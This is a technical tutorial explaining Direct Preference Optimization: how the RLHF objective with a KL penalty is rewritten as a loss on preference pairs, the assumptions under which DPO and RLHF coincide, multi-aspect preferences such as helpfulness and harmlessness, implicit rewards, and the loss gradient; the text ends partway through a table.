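# Direct Preference Optimization: how the objective works and how it is extended to several aspect-specific preferences

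## What does a reader need to know about training on preferences?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT. RLHF first fits a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model by trial and error to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the marked pairs, without a scoring model or trial and error.

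Both methods belong to post-training, the training that happens after a model has learned to predict the next piece of text on a very large body of web data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction tuning (which teaches a model to answer questions at all), preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference tuning dominated the field in 2023. As of late 2026, it is one stage among several, and much of the growth in computing power has gone into the checkable tasks. Preference tuning is still needed for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact, or whether an answer is safe to give.

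### The language model as a policy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.18. For longer responses the products become absurdly small (200 tokens at 0.8 each give about $4 \times 10^{-20}$), so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

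The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a token-by-token version, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Preference methods mostly evaluate complete responses, so for them it is easier to think of the policy as the language model's probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt.

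The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses, often written by people for the purpose, and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each response given its prompt. Only the response tokens count towards the loss (the quantity that training minimizes); the prompt supplies context. This works well for teaching a format, but the data contains only positive examples, so nothing in it marks one answer as worse than another. Writing ideal answers is also hard, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

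A preference pair records one such judgment. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). A labeller can produce several pairs at once by ranking more than two responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers did this for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later followed. They ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The judgments were noisy, since the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

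### From comparisons to rewards

Since people disagree, a description of their preferences has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

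A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of preference, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. (That 73% has nothing to do with the labellers' agreement rate. At a gap of 1, two people who judge independently give the same answer only 61% of the time; for them to agree 73% of the time the gap must be about 1.6.)

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change its result. The derivation of DPO depends on this property. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people mostly favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, because no three reward values can produce that pattern. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems a fair description.

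### The three stages of RLHF

InstructGPT is still the clearest example of the RLHF pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that scored highly on the reward model, using 31,000 prompts without human labels.

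The reward model is itself a language model, with the final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Its training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the label:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. This is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, so much higher accuracy would be hard to achieve. But the reward is still a rough proxy for what people want, and a policy that maximises it without restraint tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

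The restraint is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

In words: draw responses from the policy, work out for each one how many times likelier it is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. (Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so this is not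 a distance in the everyday sense.)

With that, the RLHF objective is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how costly it is to move away from the reference model. In the two-response example, let the first response have reward 1 and the second reward 0. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected reward by 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$ the move costs 0.04 and is well worth making; with $\beta = 2$ it costs 0.74 and the policy does better to stay where it was. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of response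 on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, where an unpenalised policy might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Why reinforcement learning, and what it costs

Ordinary gradient descent, the method that trains the reward model, cannot be applied directly to the objective. The objective averages over responses that the policy itself generates, and generating text is a series of discrete choices between tokens. One cannot differentiate through those choices to get from the score of a finished text back to the parameters. Reinforcement learning uses sampled responses instead. The policy generates some responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse-than-expected responses less likely.

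Updates of this kind are noisy, and a large one can badly damage the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, addresses both problems. To reduce the noise, it uses another network, the value model, to predict the future reward at each token, which gives a steadier baseline for judging whether a result is better than expected. To limit how much the policy can change on one batch of text, PPO's objective gives no further gain for pushing a token's probability beyond a narrow range around its value at the time of sampling.

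This approach needs four large models (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), whereas supervised fine-tuning needs one. The policy must also generate new text throughout training, which is slow. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists newer algorithms that don't need a value model, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes its baseline from several responses to the same prompt. These algorithms still need sampling and some source of reward.

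Reinforcement learning remains in use. Lambert reports that it still does better than simpler methods, including DPO, but requires a much larger investment in infrastructure. He admits that the advantage is hard to quantify. The case for DPO is therefore mainly that it is simpler and cheaper.

### More than one criterion

Everything so far assumes that one response is simply better than the other. Take the prompt "How do I open my front door without the key?" Answer A gives step-by-step instructions for picking the lock. Answer B declines and suggests calling a locksmith. A is better on helpfulness, but B is better on harmlessness, since the person asking may be trying to get into someone else's home. Helpfulness and harmlessness are two aspects, meaning separate criteria for comparing responses. In a conflicting pair like this one, each response is better on a different aspect.

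A labeller who has to give a single judgement must resolve the conflict, and the result depends on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues report that they asked labellers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what they really cared about. Given the same pair of answers about the lock, labellers could therefore have preferred A in training and B in the evaluation.

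An alternative is to ask about each aspect separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) did this for helpfulness and harmlessness, and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry preference model to each. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains the split by the concern that ordinary RLHF may overemphasise helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. Dai and colleagues then maximised the helpfulness reward under a limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that their method offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to respect such a limit.

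A simpler way to get back to one number is a weighted sum of rewards. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on helpfulness,

$$r_w(x, y) = w \, r_{\text{help}}(x, y) + (1 - w) \, r_{\text{harmless}}(x, y).$$

Suppose answer A has a helpfulness reward of 3 and a harmlessness reward of −2, and answer B has 1 on both. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1 - w$ on harmlessness, the weighted sums at $w = 0.5$ are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so B scores higher. At $w = 0.8$ they are 2 and 1, so A scores higher. The two answers tie at $w = 0.6$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an aspect on which labellers rarely disagree has larger reward gaps than one on which they often disagree, so it has more influence on the sum even when the weights are equal.

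Different weights lead to different trained policies. Here are four imaginary policies, with their average scores out of ten on each aspect and the weighted sum at three values of $w$.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at $w = 0.2$ | Sum at $w = 0.5$ | Sum at $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| L | 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| M | 3 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
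| N | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Policy N is a bad choice however one weighs the two aspects, because L is better on both. Moving between any two of K, L and M gains on one aspect and loses on the other. These three policies form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that one cannot improve on one aspect without losing on another. Which point on the front is best depends on one's values, and no amount of training data about the separate aspects can determine it.

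The table also shows a limit of weighted sums. L is on the front, yet no weight selects it. It beats K only when $w$ is below 0.5 and beats M only when $w$ is above 0.57. A developer who tried every weight would find K and M and never the compromise. (If one may toss a coin between K and M for each prompt, the average is 6 and 5.5, which is better than L, so the gap matters only when the choice is among the four as they stand.)

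The RLHF objective contains a reward $r$, but DPO does not train a reward model. How, then, can it optimize that objective? And what does DPO learn when several criteria, each with its own reward, favour different responses?

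## How does the RLHF objective become a loss on preference pairs?

DPO does not need a reward model because a reward function and its optimal policy contain nearly the same information. For any reward, a short formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Rearranging this formula gives the reward in terms of that policy. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and obtained a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model and the labelled pairs.

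### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose one already knows the reward $r$. The RLHF objective is an average over prompts, so if the policy may have any distribution at all for each prompt, one can solve the problem one prompt at a time. For a prompt $x$, the definition of the KL divergence lets us put both parts of the objective under a single average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

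Now take out a factor of $-\beta$ and write $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$. The two logarithms merge:

$$-\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and whatever stands in the denominator. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not sum to 1. Dividing by their sum fixes that. The sum has a name, the partition function:

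$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

The old denominator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every response, its logarithm comes out of the average, and the objective for this prompt becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

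The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when the policy is $\pi^*$ and lowers the objective otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. The probability $\pi^*$ gives each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For example, suppose three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, with $\beta = 1$. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is 1, 2.72 and 7.39, gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. These sum to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing by it gives an optimal policy of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The objective at this policy is $\log 2.79 \approx 1.03$. Staying at the reference model gives 0.70. Always answering $y_3$ gives only 0.39, because a divergence of 1.61 is subtracted from the reward of 2.

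The formula is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work in reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces the same expression to models of human choice, where the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information.

Training a reward model and applying the formula directly is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{1021}$ different responses of 200 tokens. Even estimating the sum from samples takes a lot of computation.

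### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of the policy $\pi^*$. The second still can't be computed, but it depends only on the prompt.

The table below applies this to the three responses, first with $\beta = 1$ and then with $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

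| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal policy, $\beta = 1$ | Implicit reward, $\beta = 1$ | Optimal policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | Implicit reward, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0.04 | −1.31 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.31 |
| $y_3$ | 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The implicit rewards in both columns are lower than the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, by 1.03 with $\beta = 1$ and by 1.31 with $\beta = 0.5$. But the gaps are right in both cases: $y_2$ is 1 above $y_1$, and $y_3$ is 1 above $y_2$. Halving $\beta$ moves the optimal policy much further from the reference model and doubles the gaps between the log-ratios, but multiplying the log-ratios by the smaller $\beta$ cancels the doubling.

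### From the reward to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gaps. Suppose the labels come from some true reward, and let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for it. Substituting the expression for the reward into the preference probability gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x)\right).$$

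The two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. This removes the only intractable quantity. If labellers instead scored each response out of five, there would be nothing to subtract and $Z(x)$ would remain.

The optimal policy is still unknown, so DPO puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. It then looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. What matters for each pair is the implicit-reward margin $m_\theta$, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With the policy's probabilities grouped together, it is

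$$m_\theta = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The probability of the observed label is $\sigma(m_\theta)$. Taking its negative logarithm and averaging over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big].$$

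The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. For each pair, it requires the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model. Since the responses are fixed, ordinary gradient descent can minimize the loss. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so the reward margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every pair.

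A label records only which response won, so the size of the reward gap has to be inferred from how often each response wins. Suppose labellers compare $y_3$ with $y_1$ many times and prefer $y_3$ in 88% of cases. The average loss over those labels is lowest when the implicit-reward margin is $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$, which is the true reward gap. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the margins, the loss is lowest when each margin equals the log-odds of the preference.

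Solving for the policy gives a formula with no reward in it at all. If labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1 - p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the example, the reference model makes $y_3$ 0.4 times as likely as $y_1$, and the labellers prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$ with odds of 7.39 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy therefore makes $y_3$ $0.4 \times 7.39 \approx 3$ times as likely as $y_1$. A smaller $\beta$ moves the policy further from the reference model for the same labels. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds are squared and the ratio is $0.4 \times 7.39^2$, or almost 22.

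The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is $\exp(r)$ for that response divided by the sum of $\exp(r)$ over those still available. Substituting the expression for the reward puts the same factor, $Z(x)^\beta$, in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels at every stage. Rafailov and colleagues give the corresponding loss, which can use a whole ranking without first splitting it into pairs.

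### Which rewards can a policy represent?

Dropping $\beta \log Z(x)$ might seem to limit what DPO can learn, since the policy now has to double as a reward function, and its probabilities must sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues show that this costs nothing. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x).$$

For our three responses, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) are equivalent, and so are the two columns of implicit rewards in the table. All the reward functions equivalent to a given one form an equivalence class.

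Two lemmas explain why the choice of reward within an equivalence class does not matter. By Lemma 1, equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, because only reward differences count, so we cannot distinguish them using preference data. By Lemma 2, they also have the same optimal policy, so we do not need to distinguish them to find it. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, and this factor cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$.

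By Theorem 1, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, if $\beta > 0$ and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. To prove this, we subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ in the class. The result equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ by the rearranged formula, and it is still in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

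There is also only one such reward in each class. Suppose that policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both gave rewards in the same class. Then $\pi'$ would equal $\pi$ times $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Both must sum to 1 over all responses, so the factor is 1 and the policies are the same. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 thus picks out one member of the class, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. (Statisticians often fix the constant in another way, by setting the reward of one chosen response to a known value.)

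Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as working "without loss of generality" in the sense that a policy can produce any pattern of preferences that some reward function can produce under the Bradley-Terry model, and that policy is already optimal for the reward. The claim concerns policies in the abstract, so a particular neural network may not be able to represent the policy. It also does not cover preferences that no reward function can produce. Implicit rewards cannot be used to compare answers to different prompts on the original scale, because the constant for each prompt is lost.

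### When do DPO and RLHF give the same policy?

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, but "equivalent to RLHF" can mean two things. One is that DPO gives the same result as the two-stage pipeline on the same data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the case where the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, the policy class contains the best-fitting policy, and both methods reach their optimum exactly. Maximum likelihood then gives the same answer whether one writes the model in terms of rewards or policies. The labels need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, since both methods fit that model to the same labels.

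The stronger interpretation is that DPO finds the optimal policy for the labellers' true reward. This holds only under four assumptions, made at different points in the derivation.

| Assumption | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| The policy class contains the optimal policy | Solving for the best policy one prompt at a time |
| Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model | Substituting the reward into the preference probability |
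| The pairs cover the possible responses | Minimising a loss that compares only the responses in the data |
| There are enough labels | Replacing true preference rates with a finite sample |

Rafailov and colleagues state the first assumption in their appendix, where they maximise over "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning every possible distribution over responses. A neural network is more restricted, since the same parameters determine its answers to all prompts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of a policy with one parameter $\theta$, which assigns three responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Starting from equal probabilities, this policy can raise the implicit reward of either of the first two responses relative to the third only by lowering that of the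 other by the same amount, so no value of $\theta$ produces the gaps in our example. DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

RLHF has a restricted policy too, but it fits the reward separately. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that with unlimited data, both methods reach the true optimum if the reward model and the policy are both expressive enough. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the reward model is expressive enough, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the policy is. They point out that InstructGPT had a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion, so we can't safely assume that the two can express the same things.

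Preference rates provide a precise test of the Bradley-Terry assumption. Zeng and colleagues derive the model by assuming that the labeller perceives each reward with an independent, Gumbel-distributed random error and picks the response whose reward seems higher. If that is right, the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C must add up to the log-odds of preferring A to C. For example, if labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1 in each case, so they must prefer A to C 88% of the time, for log-odds of 2. If they actually prefer A to C 80% of the time, they still rank the three responses consistently, but no reward function fits all three rates under this model. Wills and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward exists exactly when the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero for every three responses, and that using a larger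 model does not help when this condition fails.

More data cannot fix this either. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained small reward networks on artificial comparisons among 16 items. When the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When the preferences did not follow the model, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6. Pukdee et al. also warn that the way pairs are produced matters. The Bradley-Terry model fits automatically if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently for each prompt, but it may not fit if the better response is made by editing the worse one, a common way to produce pairs cheaply.

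Coverage matters because the loss includes only responses that appear in pairs. Suppose the data for our example compares only $y_1$ with $y_2$. With $\beta = 1$, the labels fix the ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s at about 0.61. The true optimum of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 has this ratio, but a policy that never produces $y_3$ and one that produces it 99% of the time can have the same ratio, and therefore the same loss. Adding comparisons between $y_2$ and $y_3$ would determine the policy. Comparing $y_1$ with $y_3$ would be unnecessary because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between them is the sum of the other two gaps.

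*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a theorem for pairs drawn from the reference model. The theorem requires a constant $C$ such that no allowed policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is then at most of the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implicit reward on responses from the reference model. Without such a constant, a policy with a small error can be arbitrarily bad. But a long response may have a reference probability of $4 \times 10^{-20}$, and if the policy can put all its probability on that response, $C$ must be at least $2.5 \times 10^{19}$, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for language models.

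RLHF can work with less coverage, because it measures the KL divergence on responses that the policy generates, and its reward scores are usually bounded. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) contains a related theorem, that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that the converse is false. As Song and colleagues describe the counterexample to the converse, DPO chooses a response to which RLHF gives zero probability. With finite rewards, RLHF can give a response zero probability only if the reference model does too, which Theorem 1 rules out. Real language models give every token a nonzero probability, so the counterexample is best read as an extreme case of poor coverage, not as a refutation of the derivation.

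The last assumption, enough labels, is hard to meet because most pairs in practice have a single label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the pair alone has no best margin. Training can recover a preference rate such as 88% only by generalising across many similar pairs, some labelled one way and some the other. The methods can also need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues study a case in which the reward depends on only a few of many features. A reward model can use this to learn from far fewer labels than DPO, even though both could represent the truth.

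*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods pursue the same objective only under a further condition, that the RLHF optimum itself gives the preferred response the higher probability. The optimum often fails to meet this condition. With $\beta = 2$ in our example, the optimal policy gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.325 and $y_2$ a probability of 0.322, although labellers prefer $y_2$ 73% of the time. The reference model favoured $y_1$, and the penalty is strong enough to keep it ahead. But it does not follow that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives. The substitution into the Bradley-Terry model is an identity whichever response the optimal policy favours, and with true preference rates the DPO loss is still lowest at exactly the RLHF optimum. The paper's example does show that this shared optimum can leave the rejected response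 more likely than the chosen one.

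## What is the implicit reward, and what does each training step change?

The implicit reward of a response measures how much training has changed its probability. It is positive if the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does, negative if it makes the response less likely, and zero if the two models agree. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so is the implicit reward:

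$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long response. Suppose the policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.82, where the reference model gives it 0.80. The log-ratio of the whole response is then about 5, so the response is roughly 140 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit reward is about 0.5.

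### What a single token's term means

Each term in the sum depends on how the response could have continued, as well as on the token it scores. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this by treating every token as a separate action. The value of an unfinished response is defined as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over completions sampled from the reference model. Before the first token, this value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. If the policy is optimal for a reward that arrives only at the end, each token's term is the value after the token minus the value before it. For the last token, the final reward replaces the value after it.

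The three responses in the earlier example have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with $\beta = 1$. Suppose $y_2$ and $y_3$ share a first token that $y_1$ does not have, and differ in their second token. The value at the start is 1.027. After the shared token, the reference model continues to $y_2$ 60% of the time and to $y_3$ 40% of the time, so the value is $\log(0.6e + 0.4e^2) \approx 1.523$. The shared token's term is therefore 0.496. The token that completes $y_3$ adds $2 - 1.523 = 0.477$, for a total of 0.973. The shared token has the same positive term in $y_2$, although the total for $y_2$ is slightly negative.

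We also can't tell from the terms which token deserved the reward. A labeller who gave $y_3$ one point for each token, and $y_2$ one point for its first token only, would produce the same totals and the same optimal policy as one who gave all the points at the end.

Researchers still use the terms as token-level feedback. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes feeding them to reinforcement learning algorithms, which avoids having to label every step of a response. However, the terms change during training. In a *Se-DPO* (2026) experiment, the ranking of tokens by the size of their terms gradually approached the final ranking, but the top fifth at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the final top fifth.

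### Ranking new responses

Scoring a new response requires running the prompt and response through both the trained model and the reference model, summing the log-probabilities of the response tokens under each, and subtracting the reference model's total from the trained model's. Multiplying the result by $\beta$ gives the implicit reward but doesn't change how responses rank.

Implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because they omit the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. Suppose the reference model's answers to "What is the capital of France?" are all perfect. The policy then stays the same as the reference model, and every answer has an implicit reward of 0. If half of the reference model's explanations of quantum gravity are terrible and half are mediocre, the policy shifts towards the mediocre ones. Their implicit reward is then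 positive, and so higher than that of a perfect answer about France.

The reference model is essential to the score. Suppose response A has a log-probability of −80 under the policy and −85 under the reference model, while response B has −60 and −55. The log-ratios are +5 and −5, so A ranks higher. Using only the policy's log-probabilities would rank B higher, perhaps just because it is shorter. *Reward Auditor* (2025) recommends scoring this way, with the reference probability set to 1, when the reference model is unavailable. But *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that ten DPO models performed clearly worse when scored without their reference models. It also notes that the publishers of some DPO models don't clearly document which reference model they used.

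Any two language models define an implicit reward, even if neither was trained with DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that the policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward. This is true by construction, so it does not show whether the reward matches anyone's preferences.

### The gradient

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m_\theta)$, where $m_\theta$ is the implicit-reward margin. Its derivative with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m_\theta)$. The margin in turn is $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's two log-probabilities, minus a reference term that does not depend on the parameters. By the chain rule,

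$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \, \sigma(-m_\theta)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the term with $y_w$ raises the log-probability of the chosen response, exactly as supervised fine-tuning on that response would, and the term with $y_l$ lowers the log-probability of the rejected response. The weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which sets how much the pair counts, is the probability of the opposite label under the implicit reward. It is close to 1 when the current ranking is wrong by a large margin and close to 0 when it is correct by a large margin.

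Here are some values for $\beta = 0.1$:

| Log-ratio of chosen response | Log-ratio of rejected response | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| +5 | −5 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
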